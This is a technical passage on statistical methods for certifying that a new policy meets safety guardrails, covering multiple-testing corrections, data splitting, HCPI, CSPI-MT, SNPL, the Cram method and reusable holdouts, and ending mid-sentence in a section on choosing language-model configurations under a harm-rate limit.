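Li and Yu combine many of these choices in one design. Their policies use a classifier's output to produce a set of possible diagnoses for a medical image, and then choose an action such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. One guardrail requires the set to contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time. The other limits severe-action errors, in which a patient with a serious condition gets a harmful action, such as when a COVID-19 case is assigned no action. They measure the rate of these errors only among severe cases, so a large number of healthy patients cannot make it look low.

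They divide the data for this stage into three equal parts. The first builds the list of candidates, the second tests the diagnoses and the third tests the actions. The tests use exact binomial bounds, each at an error rate of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M(1+G)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the overall error rate of 5%, $M$ is the number of policies and $G$ is the number of groups of severe patients, including one group for all of them together. For chest X-rays there were 2,394 policies and four groups. This makes 11,970 tests, each at an error rate of about 0.000004.

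Dividing by the number of groups lets Li and Yu make a separate claim about each disease. A hospital that wanted only the two overall guardrails could use $\varepsilon/M$, because a policy has to pass both. It would then need about 13% fewer severe cases to certify a 1% limit with no errors.

Li and Yu calculate how many severe cases the test for all severe patients would need even if a policy made no errors.

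| Data | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 2% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retinal images | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

Li and Yu's results match the table. They certified policies for chest X-rays and skin lesions at the 5% limit and certified nothing at 1% or 2%. The retinal policy made no errors on its 65 severe cases, but its upper bound was still 13.2%. When no policy passes, their method still returns one, with a label that describes its observed performance but does not certify it. A company that wants the protection of a baseline would have to keep its existing policy instead.

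Certifying a policy for all severe cases together does not certify it for each disease. At the 5% limit, the skin-lesion policy also passed for melanoma, with 302 cases, but Li and Yu did not claim that it passed for squamous-cell carcinoma. The large number of candidates is only part of the reason. Even if the policy were tested alone at an error rate of 5%, zero errors in 42 cases would give an upper limit of 6.9%, and certifying a 5% limit takes at least 59 cases.

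Li and Yu also simulated 100 policies whose true error rate was 1.1%, just over a limit of 1%. With the full correction, at least one policy passed in no more than 0.25% of runs, far below the 5% allowed overall. The simulation overstates how cautious the correction is, because the 5% is shared among five tests per policy and the simulation included only one of them. For the included tests alone, the correction allows a false pass in at most 1% of runs.

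They then tried shortlists for the chest X-rays, ranking policies on the first part of the data. With one candidate instead of 2,394, the number of error-free severe cases needed for the 1% limit fell from 1,233 to 459, still more than the 366 available. The shortlists of 50 or fewer that they report left out the policy selected from the full list. The policy chosen from these shortlists made four errors on the 366 severe cases, compared with two for the policy from the full list.

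Removing the correction would not have changed the result. A policy with a true error rate of 1% makes two errors or fewer in 366 cases about 29% of the time, so the policy with two errors would have failed even if Li and Yu had picked it in advance. That policy's error rate on separate test data was 0.5%. If that is its true rate, it would need about 2,000 severe cases to have an 80% chance of passing the 1% limit when tested alone, and about 9,000 with the full correction.

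## Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

Corrections for multiple testing make the test stricter as the list of candidates grows. Data splitting avoids this. The company picks one policy using part of the data, the tuning set, and tests only that policy on the rest. It can search through any number of policies and still test the chosen one at the full error rate.

This works because the test set had no influence on the choice. Once the tuning set is fixed, so is the chosen policy $\hat\pi$, and the test treats it like a policy picked in advance. If it is unsafe, it passes with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the tuning set contained. Averaging over all possible tuning sets gives

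$$P(\hat\pi\ \text{is unsafe and passes}) = E\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi\ \text{unsafe}\}\;P(\hat\pi\ \text{passes}\mid\text{tuning set})\big]\le\alpha.$$

The company can also test every guardrail at the full error rate, as it could for any single policy picked in advance.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. With equal halves, every true ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A policy with a ratio of 3 on all the data has a ratio of 2.12 on half, and its chance of passing at an error rate of 10% falls from 96% to 80%. The company also has to pick this policy using the tuning set. Suppose the other nine candidates are exactly on the limit, and all ten estimates are independent with equal standard errors. The good policy then has the highest estimate in the tuning set only 71% of the time, so the company picks and certifies it 57% of the time. Testing all ten on the full data with a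 Bonferroni correction would certify it 75% of the time.

For a short list of candidates written in advance, splitting the data can be worse than testing every candidate on all of it and dividing the error rate by the number of candidates. The main advantage of splitting is that it needs no list. If an algorithm adjusts a policy's parameters continuously, there is no number of candidates to divide by.

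### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas and colleagues faced this situation in their 2015 paper. Their method, often abbreviated HCPI, puts a fifth of the data in the tuning set and the rest in the test set. It then searches for a policy that should do well and also pass the test. For each policy it considers, it uses the tuning data to predict the lower confidence bound that the test set will give. In the version based on the t-test, the prediction is roughly

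$$\hat G_{tune}-c\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{tune}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $c$ is the critical value and $m$ is the number of observations in the test set. Among the policies with a predicted bound above the limit, the method picks the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. It then runs the real test once and returns either this policy or "No Solution Found".

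The predictions tend to be too optimistic because the search favours policies that did well by chance in the tuning set. With a 20/80 split, the test set is four times the size of the tuning set, so the predicted ratio is twice the one observed in tuning. The best of ten independent useless policies has an observed ratio of about 1.5 on average. The method would predict a ratio of 3 for it in the test set and, at an error rate of 10%, a 96% chance of passing, when its real chance is 10%.

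Thomas and colleagues call this overfitting and reduce it by keeping the new policy close to the baseline. They consider only mixtures that follow the new policy with some probability and the baseline otherwise. They set that probability by cross-validation, repeatedly choosing a policy on most of the tuning data and checking it on the rest. This helps a lot when data are scarce. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, a version of the method with a finite-sample bound could improve the policy with 900 recorded runs, or with only 400 when cross-validation was added.

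The number of runs needed also depended on the choice of bound. With 50 runs, the finite-sample version never changed the policy in 100 trials. Versions that used a t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, needed fewer runs than the finite-sample version. With 5,000 runs, all three found an optimal policy.

If a company repeats the procedure as new data arrive, the error rate applies to each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one unsafe policy over $k$ rounds was at most twice the error rate. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k$ times the error rate, so ten rounds at 5% carry a risk of up to 50%.

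The safety limit in HCPI is also a fixed number, which Thomas and colleagues set in their experiments to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Cho and colleagues object that the test then ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The company will reject good policies if the estimate is too high and may adopt policies worse than the initial one if it is too low. Cho and colleagues' own tests directly estimate the difference in performance between the candidate and the initial policy.

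### Choosing by the chance of passing

HCPI treats a predicted pass as a yes-or-no matter, so a policy that barely clears the limit counts the same as one that clears it easily. CSPI, the single-candidate method in *CSPI-MT*, uses a probability instead. It picks the cutoff with the largest value of

$$\hat G\cdot\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat G\sqrt m}{\hat\sigma}-c\right),$$

which is the estimated gain times the estimated chance of passing.

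In an invented example, candidate A has an estimated gain of 0.5 percentage points and a predicted ratio of 1.3, while B has an estimated gain of 0.4 points and a predicted ratio of 2.5. At an error rate of 10%, both have predicted bounds above zero, so HCPI would pick A for its larger estimated gain. But A has an estimated 51% chance of passing, and B has an estimated 89% chance. Multiplying each gain by its chance of passing gives 0.25 for A and 0.36 for B, so CSPI picks B.

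The estimated chance still comes from a small tuning set and is too high for candidates that did well there by luck. CSPI-MT therefore tests a shortlist of correlated cutoffs together, using the sup-t bound. If several pass, it re-estimates their gains on the entire dataset and returns the one with the largest. The guarantee holds whichever passing cutoff the company picks, even though the test data is used twice, because the joint test limits the chance that any unsafe cutoff on the shortlist passes.

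Cho and colleagues compared both methods with HCPI on simulated data and on a French experiment that randomly assigned 33,797 unemployed people to a private or a public job-counselling programme. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Each policy gave public counselling to everyone above some age, and the baseline gave everyone private counselling. Each simulated dataset contained 25,000 people drawn with replacement. All the methods used a 20/80 split, with 500 simulations at each error rate.

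| Data | Average effect of treatment | Baseline | Detection rate of CSPI and CSPI-MT at a 5% error rate, compared with HCPI's t-test version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | Equal to a score between −2 and 2 | Treat nobody | More than double |
| Synthetic, stepped | 4 for scores of at least 1.5, −2 for scores of at most −1.5, otherwise 0 | Treat everyone | More than double |
| French job counselling | Estimated from the data | Private counselling for all | 50% higher |

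The finite-sample version of HCPI, which detected nothing in any of the three cases, used a Hoeffding-type bound. Here it subtracts

$$b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m}}$$

from the estimated gain, with $b$ set to 66 for the synthetic data and 5.6 for the job data. With 20,000 people in the test set and an error rate of 5%, the deduction on the job data is 9.7 percentage points of employment. In the linear case, the best possible policy gains 0.5, and the deduction falls below that only with more than about 104,000 test observations.

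The comparison with the t-test version does not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better, because the methods also used different estimators. HCPI used inverse-propensity weighting, while CSPI and CSPI-MT used doubly robust estimates. In the synthetic data, two background characteristics explain about 93% of the variation in outcomes within each treatment group, and Cho and colleagues gave their methods the correct type of model for predicting outcomes. A more precise estimator would have raised the detection rate even with the same rule for choosing. Cho and colleagues say the improvement was smaller on the job data because the predictions were harder to learn there.

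Testing several cutoffs helped most in the stepped case. Every cutoff between −1.5 and 1.5 has the same true gain of 0.25, because each withdraws treatment from everyone the treatment harms and from some people it does not affect. But the unaffected people add noise, and the cutoff at 1.5 switches seven times as many people as the one at −1.5, so its ratio of gain to noise is lower by a factor of about 2.6. If noise in the tuning set makes a high cutoff look best, CSPI tests only that cutoff, which is hard to certify. CSPI-MT tests several and always includes the one that seemed most likely to pass.

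### How much data to use for choosing

The best split depends on how hard the choice is. The next table gives the chance of choosing and certifying a good policy from a list of ten at an error rate of 10%. A good policy has a true ratio of 3 on the full data, or 6 with four times as much data.

| Share used for choosing | One good policy, nine on the limit | The same list with four times the data | Ten near-copies of a good policy |
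|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 85% | 92% |
| 50% | 57% | 99% | 80% |
| 80% | 44% | 92% | 52% |
| No split, Bonferroni | 75% | Over 99% | 75% |

When only one candidate is good, the company too often picks the wrong one with a 20% tuning set, and an 80% tuning set leaves too little data for the test. An even split works best of the three. When the candidates are near-copies, any choice will do, so the company should save nearly all its data for the test. Splitting then beats Bonferroni, although the sup-t bound on the full data would do better, at close to 96%.

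Using 20% of the data to choose a policy, as Thomas and colleagues and Cho and colleagues do, suits a search among similar policies whose broad shape is already known. A company that also has to learn who responds to a treatment needs a larger share. The right share depends on the true effects, which the company does not know before it splits the data. It can simulate the choice using past experiments, but it has to settle on a share before it sees any test results.

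The analyst must also keep the first split, because a different random split of the same data may select a different policy and change the test result. An analyst who keeps splitting the data until a policy passes is back to hypothesis fishing, and the 10% error rate no longer holds.

### Leaving uncertain cases to the baseline

A tuning set is often too small to identify the best policy but large enough to rule out most of the bad ones. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this to decide which people a new policy should leave alone.

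Their algorithm divides the tuning set in half. It uses the first half to find the policy with the highest estimated value and every other policy whose estimated value is close enough that noise could explain the difference. For each of these near-optimal policies, it creates a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the apparent best. It uses the second half to choose among these versions, scoring each abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small artificial bonus. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions. The baseline applies wherever the chosen policy abstains.

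Abstaining, or leaving some people to the baseline, can make a policy easier to certify, because people whom the candidate and the baseline treat alike add no noise to the estimated gap. If two policies have nearly the same value, the people they treat differently make little overall difference to that value, so leaving them to the baseline should reduce the candidate's value only slightly. But abstaining too often lowers the ratio of the gap to the noise, because the policy then also leaves out people who would have benefited.

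Sawarni and colleagues try five bonuses between 0 and 0.2 and test the resulting policies one after another on the test set, returning the first that passes. Each test uses a fifth of the overall error rate. At an overall rate of 5%, this raises the critical value from 1.64 to 2.33, so a policy needs about 60% more test data for an 80% chance of passing. The five policies come from the same tuning data and are probably similar, so a sup-t bound might reduce the extra data needed.

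They also prove that, counting the bonus, the shortfall from the best policy in the class shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for methods that must always decide. This does not guarantee how much the deployed policy gains, because the company never receives the bonus, and because the result values an abstention at the average of the two treatments, while the final policy uses the baseline.

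Their simulations compared the abstention method with two versions of HCPI and with a simpler rule that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 observations or fewer, the simpler rule did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often, and the policies it returned had the largest average gain. Its error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5%. The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting, but the appendix gives 500. With 100 repetitions, a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

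These simulations are easier than the text-message case. The treatment raised or lowered each person's outcome by 0.67 on average, and the standard deviation of the added noise was at most 1. In Cho and colleagues' synthetic data, the noise was much larger than the effects. Sawarni and colleagues also did not compare their method with CSPI-MT, so it is unclear which would detect more when effects are small.

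### Using nearly all the data for both tasks

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, replace the single split with a sequence of them. They divide the data at random into, say, 20 batches. An algorithm learns a policy from batch 1, and batches 2 to 20 measure how much better it is than the baseline. The algorithm then learns a new policy from batches 1 and 2, and batches 3 to 20 measure how much better it is than the previous policy. This continues until the algorithm has learned from all the data. The final policy's advantage over the baseline is the sum of the steps:

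$$V(\hat\pi_T)-V(\pi_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\hat\pi_t)-V(\hat\pi_{t-1})\big],\qquad \hat\pi_0=\pi_0.$$

When the method measures a step, it uses only data that the algorithm had not yet seen. The policy usually changes most in the early steps, when many batches remain for testing. Later steps have less test data, but by then the policy changes for only a few people, which adds little noise.

Across 77 simulated settings, this lowered the standard error by more than 40% compared with using 80% of the data for learning and 20% for testing. It also produced better policies, since the algorithm could learn from all the data. For a policy with a true ratio of 1 in the 20% test set, a 40% lower standard error would raise the chance of passing at a 10% error rate from 39% to 65%.

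Jia and colleagues estimate that a split would need a test set about three times as large, or some 60% of the data, to match the precision of the Cram method. A company that kept 80% for testing, as HCPI does, would therefore get a slightly smaller standard error than with the Cram method, but would have only 20% of the data to learn from.

They also applied the method to a trial of oestrogen treatment in 502 men with advanced prostate cancer, to learn which patients to treat. The baseline was giving everyone a placebo.

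| | Cram method | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain in survival (months) | 7.77 | 3.90 |
| Standard error | 4.42 | 6.65 |
| Observed ratio | 1.76 | 0.59 |

At an error rate of 10%, the Cram policy would pass and the policy from the split would fail, partly because the Cram policy's standard error is smaller. If the split had given the same estimate of 3.90 with a standard error of 4.42, its ratio would have been 0.88, still too low. The Cram policy also has a larger estimate, which may reflect a better policy or luck.

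The Cram method's guarantee holds only in large samples. It also requires the policy to stabilize, with the share of people whose treatment changes at step $t$ shrinking faster than $1/t$. When effects are small relative to the noise, the policy that looks best may keep changing as batches arrive. Jia and colleagues can make any algorithm stabilize by giving each new policy less and less weight, but this limits what the algorithm can learn from later batches.

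No data remain to measure the last step. In the simulations, this step often still improved the policy slightly, so the estimates were a little too low. An estimate that is too low is harmless for a safety test, but if the last step made the policy worse, the estimate would be too high. Keeping the second-to-last policy removes this bias.

The theory also assumes that the learned policy stays clearly different from the baseline as the data grow. If the treatment helps almost nobody, a good algorithm may learn a policy nearly identical to the baseline, and the normal approximation is then not guaranteed to hold. The method evaluates one algorithm's learned policy on one outcome. A company that ran it with ten algorithms and adopted the best result would again have to correct for choosing among ten.

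## Shortlisting and testing on the same data

Splitting the data weakens both the shortlisting and the test, because each gets only part of the data. SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) uses all the test data for both. It cuts the list of candidates to ten, then tests those ten on the same observations. This is normally invalid, because luck that puts a policy on the shortlist also helps it pass the test. Cho and colleagues make the shortlist depend so little on any single observation that testing at a slightly stricter error rate corrects for the reuse.

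### Stability

A shortlisting algorithm is $\epsilon$-stable if replacing one observation changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one observation, and any set $E$ of possible shortlists,

$$P(\mathcal A(D)\in E)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(\mathcal A(D')\in E).$$

Both data sets are fixed, so the probability comes from the algorithm's random choices. A rule that makes no random choices cannot be stable unless it ignores the data. For example, suppose a rule shortlists every policy with a lower bound above zero. Swapping one user can move a bound from just below zero to just above it, which changes the probability of shortlisting that policy from zero to one. SNPL therefore adds random noise. The definition of stability comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without revealing much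 about any one person in the data.

With thousands of observations, many small influences can add up. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced a measure of the total called approximate max-information. It limits how much more likely any event becomes when an algorithm's output meets the data that produced it instead of fresh data. If the company tested the shortlist on fresh data at an error rate of $\alpha'$, at least one bound would be too high with probability at most $\alpha'$. If it tests on the same data, that probability is at most

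$$\alpha'\exp\!\Big(\frac{n\epsilon^2}{2}+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\Big)+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the corrected error rate:

$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\epsilon^2}{2}-\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\Big).$$

Cho and colleagues set $\epsilon=\gamma/\sqrt n$ with $\gamma=0.1$. The sample size then cancels out, and with the best $\delta$ (about 0.0013), an error rate of 10% becomes 8.1%. For ten policies and two guardrails, this raises the Bonferroni critical value by only about 0.07 standard errors. With 12,000 observations, replacing one user changes the probability of any shortlist by less than 0.1%.

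### The algorithm

SNPL requires $B$, the most that replacing one observation can change a policy's lower bound. Let $\eta$ be the maximum length of the shortlist. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a random threshold from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, with scale $2B\eta/\epsilon$.
2. Take the next policy on the list and compute its lower bound on every guardrail. Its score is the smallest of these bounds.
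3. Add fresh Laplace noise with scale $4B\eta/\epsilon$ to the score, and shortlist the policy if the result exceeds the threshold.
4. Stop when the shortlist has ten policies or the list runs out.
5. Compute joint lower bounds for the shortlisted policies at the corrected error rate, without noise.
6. Among the policies with every bound above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, return the baseline.

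The noise affects only which policies reach the test. An unsafe policy that gets onto the shortlist by accident still has to pass the test in the fifth step. The asymptotic version uses sup-t bounds in that step instead of empirical Bernstein bounds.

The limit of ten comes from a rule of thumb that Cho and colleagues derived for the finite-sample bounds. It grows with the square root of the number of candidates, and 2,949 candidates with two guardrails give about ten. The shorter list makes the bounds much narrower. With 12,000 observations, a policy that switches every user needs an estimated gain in retention of about 5.0 percentage points to pass as one of ten, compared with 7.3 points under a Bonferroni correction for the full list. (This assumes, as before, that half of users stay.)

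### Results on the text-message data

Cho and colleagues compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all 2,949 policies and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose a policy. With finite-sample guarantees and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of the 300 runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative, and its average gain in retention was 150% larger. At 8,000 observations, SNPL's detection rate was more than 60 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. They describe this as a 300% improvement, which implies that the best alternative returned a new policy in about 20% of runs.

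The advantage was smaller with asymptotic guarantees. At 1,000 observations, SNPL raised the detection rate from roughly 60% to 90%. At 4,000, it still had the highest detection rate, but Bonferroni had a larger average gain in retention. Cho and colleagues explain that once the bounds are narrow enough, Bonferroni can pick the best policy from the full list, while SNPL can only pick from its shortlist.

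SNPL and Bonferroni made no false certifications in any of these settings. But the runs all resampled the same 13,000 test observations, and the "true" values were estimates from the company's own data. If luck in the original sample made a policy look one standard error too good, the policy had that advantage in every run. This probably makes the detection rates too high, because the candidates that look best out of 2,949 tend to have benefited from luck. The absence of errors shows mainly that SNPL's certifications matched the original data, and a new sample of users could give different results.

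The data-splitting methods may also have been weaker than necessary. HCPI originally chose a policy by the bound predicted for the test set, but Cho and colleagues' pseudocode uses the bound from the tuning set. If no policy's tuning-set bound is above zero, the rule picks the policy with the highest bound.

Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound on the tuning data can favour policies that nearly copy the baseline. Suppose the company tunes on 3,000 of 12,000 observations, and one candidate switches everyone and has a true effect of raising retention by six percentage points. The finite-sample deduction on the tuning set is about 8.1 points, so this candidate's bound is −2.1 on average. A near-copy of the baseline has almost no gain but also almost no noise, so its bound is about −1.4 and the rule selects it. The near-copy then fails the test because its gain is too small to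 certify. The other candidate would have passed on the remaining 9,000 observations 87% of the time.

### How much noise the algorithm adds

Cho and colleagues attribute SNPL's advantage to its use of the data to prune the list. Their formulas can be used to check how much the data actually influence the shortlist. In the finite-sample version,

$$B=\frac{2\xi}{n}+\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{3}{\alpha'}\Big)\,t},\qquad t=\frac{6\xi^2}{n(n-1)},$$

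where the expression for $t$ simplifies theirs. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and an experiment that splits users evenly, $\xi$ is 4. With $\alpha'=0.081$, $B$ comes to about $34.3/n$. The noise on each policy's score therefore has scale

$$\frac{4B\eta}{\epsilon}=\frac{4\times 34.3\times 10}{0.1\,\sqrt n}\approx\frac{13{,}700}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 12,000 observations, the noise scale is about 125. The first term of $B$ alone would give $3{,}200/\sqrt n$, or about 29. But retention lies between 0 and 1, so no policy's true gain or loss can exceed 1, and realistic candidates differ by a few hundredths. If one policy's score is 0.05 higher than another's, its chance of being shortlisted is at most 0.02 percentage points higher. The asymptotic version has roughly twice as much noise at the same sample size, with a scale of about 860 at 1,000 observations.

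Cho and colleagues point out that the noise vanishes as the sample grows, so with large data sets the shortlist should consist mostly of safe policies. This is true in the limit, but the noise would fall to a scale of 0.01 only at about 1.9 trillion observations. The noise and the standard error both shrink with the square root of the sample size, so for a policy that switches everyone, the noise is nearly 10,000 times the standard error at every sample size.

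Other settings reduce the noise, but not enough. The table uses the same formulas with 12,000 observations and an overall error rate of 10%.

| $\gamma$ | Corrected error rate | Noise with a shortlist of ten | Noise with a shortlist of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 125 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 15 | 1.5 |

Even in the last row, the noise on a single policy's score is larger than any possible true gain in retention, and the company would have to test at an error rate of 1.1%.

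If these formulas describe what Cho and colleagues ran, the shortlist hardly depends on the data. Each policy is shortlisted more or less at random, with a probability set by the random threshold. The algorithm usually finds its ten policies among the first 20 or so candidates, and 95% of the time among the first 65. The pseudocode doesn't specify the order of the candidates. If the order is random, the shortlist is ten random policies. If it goes from low cutoffs to high ones, the shortlist consists of policies with low cutoffs.

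None of this threatens the safety guarantee, because a shortlist that ignores the test data is as valid as one fixed in advance. But it suggests that SNPL's high detection rates instead come from testing ten policies rather than 2,949, and from using all the data to test them. For a random ten to succeed in 99.3% of runs, at least 39% of the candidates would have to pass, on average, when tested as one of ten. That is possible in the text-message case, because the company built its candidates from more than a million observations to offer good trade-offs between retention and cost.

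Cho and colleagues do not report the obvious check, which is to draw ten policies at random, correct for ten tests, and compare the detection rate with SNPL's. If the rates were the same, a company could do better by choosing the ten with the data it used to build the candidates. This would require no added noise and would let the company test at the full 10%.

### Results on synthetic data

SNPL did much worse in the artificial example with higher signal-to-noise ratios. Each simulated data set had 1,000 people with three characteristics spread evenly between 0 and 1. The treatment raised the second outcome but lowered the chance of a good result on the goal outcome by up to 0.5, depending on the second characteristic. The baseline policy treated everyone whose first characteristic was below 0.5. A new policy had to improve the goal outcome and keep at least 90% of the baseline's value on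 the second outcome. The candidates were threshold rules on five scores.

The table shows the results for 2,500 candidates. The last column is the average gain in the runs that returned a new policy, calculated as the average gain over all runs divided by the detection rate.

| Procedure | Detection rate | Average gain over all runs | Average gain per new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 0.12 |
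| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| Split, 25% for choosing | 51% | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| Split, 50% for choosing | 40% | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| Split, 75% for choosing | 21% | 0.018 | 0.09 |

SNPL's detection rate was 23% with 1,000 candidates and 19% with 500. No method falsely certified a policy. Cho and colleagues conclude that their settings suit long lists and low ratios, and they plan to look for better settings for other cases. They recommend splitting the data, with a small share used for choosing, when the list is long and the ratios are high, and Bonferroni when the list is short.

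The last column also provides evidence about the shortlist. SNPL's average gain of 0.12 is close to the largest possible in this example, 0.125, which comes from treating nobody. SNPL must therefore nearly always have returned a policy that treats hardly anyone. Such policies are poor choices for a safety test because they give up the treatment's benefit on the second outcome, where their true ratio is only about 1, compared with about 6 on the goal outcome. Policies with cutoffs nearer the middle balance the two outcomes and have a ratio of up to about 3.6 on both.

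If the list began with the lowest cutoffs and SNPL stopped after about the first 20 policies, most of its shortlist would be nearly the same as treating nobody. At least one shortlisted policy would pass in about 23% of runs, close to the detection rates that Cho and colleagues report for all three lists. If ten policies were instead drawn at random from all 2,500, a rough calculation suggests that at least one would pass in more than half the runs, with a smaller gain each time. The reported results therefore fit a shortlist taken from the start of the list better than a random shortlist or one selected using the data. If the text-message experiment used the same code, its detection rates may depend on which policies happened to come first. This is an inference from published formulas and averages, and running the code with the list in a different order would test it directly.

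### The reusable holdout

The company in the text-message case writes its list of candidates before it looks at the test set. Dwork and colleagues study a harder case, in which an analyst keeps proposing new ideas after seeing earlier results on the same test set, or holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout. It compares the average of any measure between 0 and 1 on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst is told only that. If they are not, the analyst has overfitted to the training data, and the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added.

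The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Thresholdout guarantees that its answers stay close to the true averages, but this does not by itself limit the chance of adopting an unsafe policy. To limit that chance, a company would have to require each policy to clear the safety limit by more than the possible error in the answer, which is hard when the gaps between the policies' effects and the limit are small.

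A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a policy passes a test. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of what the analyst has learned from the holdout. If each history fits in $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ of them, so the chance of an error in the next step grows by at most a factor of $2^k$. After ten unrestricted yes-or-no answers, the maximum factor is 1,024.

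The factor is much smaller if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a company tests up to 20 policies one at a time, designs each new policy after hearing that the last one failed, and stops at the first pass. Before the twentieth test, the only possible history is nineteen failures. The company could have written down in advance which policy it would propose at each stage, so the 20 policies are effectively a fixed list, and testing each one at $\alpha/20$ is valid. This works only if the company learns only that each policy failed. If it also sees the estimates, it can use them to design a policy that fits the noise in this test set.

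### Correcting only for plausible choices

A correction for all 2,949 candidates includes many that had no chance of being selected. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) proposes correcting only for the choices that the data could plausibly have led to. The basic method uses a small part of the error rate to find these choices and the rest to build intervals that hold for all of them at once. It adds no noise to the selection and uses all the data for both steps.

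Their simplest example has two independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1, and an interval for whichever is larger. The overall error rate is 10%, of which a twentieth goes to deciding whether the runner-up could have won. If the estimates are more than

$$2\sqrt2\times 2.81\approx 7.9$$

standard errors apart, the method ignores the runner-up, and the interval extends 1.67 standard errors in each direction. Otherwise it uses the ordinary correction for two, which extends 1.95. An interval for one estimate picked in advance would extend 1.64, so a clear winner gets almost the same interval as if nobody had made a choice.

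The method guarantees that the interval misses the true effect of the selected option at most 10% of the time, averaged over all the options that might have been selected. A refined version is never worse than the full correction, unlike the conditional and hybrid methods for inference on winners. Zrnic and Fithian also find it easier to apply when the analyst selects several options at once, such as all those with estimates above a threshold. In one example with 1,000 points on a time series, correcting only for the points near or above the threshold made the uncertainty band about 1.5 times narrower.

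This method suits a company that wants to test every policy that looks safe. The correction must cover those policies and any that nearly qualified, but clearly unsafe policies add almost nothing to it. The benefit is small when signal-to-noise ratios are low. In the example with two estimates, if the winner has an observed ratio of 4, the runner-up is ruled out only if its ratio is below about −3.9. If most candidates are within a few standard errors of the limit, most of them remain plausible and the correction stays nearly as large as before. The intervals also protect against errors in both directions, while a safety test needs only the lower end. Zrnic and Fithian suggest it would be worthwhile to combine their method with a one-sided correction.

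### Policies that vary less between experiments

Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, use stability for a different purpose, to reduce how much the value of the learned policy varies between experiments. An organisation usually runs one experiment and adopts one policy, and an unlucky sample can produce a bad policy even if the learning algorithm does well on average. They call an algorithm welfare stable if replacing one person in the experiment changes the value of the learned policy only slightly, and they show that this limits both the variation and the chance that the value is very low.

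Their method, policy-vote bagging, learns a policy on each of many random subsamples. Each policy votes on whether to treat a person, and the share of votes for treatment becomes that person's probability of treatment. If each subsample contains 1,000 of 12,000 people, any one person appears in about a twelfth of the subsamples. Replacing that person can therefore change any treatment probability by at most about 8 percentage points, even if the underlying algorithm is very unstable. Smaller subsamples make the policy more stable, but each vote is based on less data. Barnhard and colleagues find that subsampling can be worthwhile when the experiment is small, estimates improve slowly with more data, and the organisation is particularly concerned about an unlucky sample.

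They compare algorithms by a quantity they call risk-aware regret,

$$W^*-E[W(\hat\pi)]+\rho\,\mathrm{Var}\big(W(\hat\pi)\big),$$

where $W(\hat\pi)$ is the value of the learned policy, $W^*$ is the highest possible value, and $\rho$ is how strongly the organisation dislikes variation. Averaging the votes has the same expected value as using a single subsample, but with less risk.

Stability does not show that a policy is safe, because an algorithm that always returned the same harmful policy would be perfectly stable. A company could use policy-vote bagging to build a candidate and then test it on separate data. Inverse-propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation both work for policies that assign treatments probabilistically, so the test would be the same as for any other policy picked in advance.

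## Choosing among language-model checkpoints, prompts and decoding settings

A company that deploys a language model has to choose among configurations. Each combines a checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in training), a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words). A configuration is a policy because it maps a request to an answer. The guardrail is often the share of harmful answers, which has to stay below a limit.

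Estimation is simpler than in the text-message case because the company can run every configuration on every test prompt, so it doesn't have to weight the data to estimate what a policy would have done. But harmful answers are rare, and a configuration's harm rate is often close to the limit, so low signal-to-noise ratios are common here too.

### A harm rate just under the limit

Suppose the limit is 1.1%, a configuration's true harm rate is 1.0%, and the company collects one answer to each of 20,000 test prompts. The configuration gives 200 harmful answers on average, 20 fewer than one exactly on the limit. The count typically varies by about 14 from one set of prompts to another, so the true ratio is

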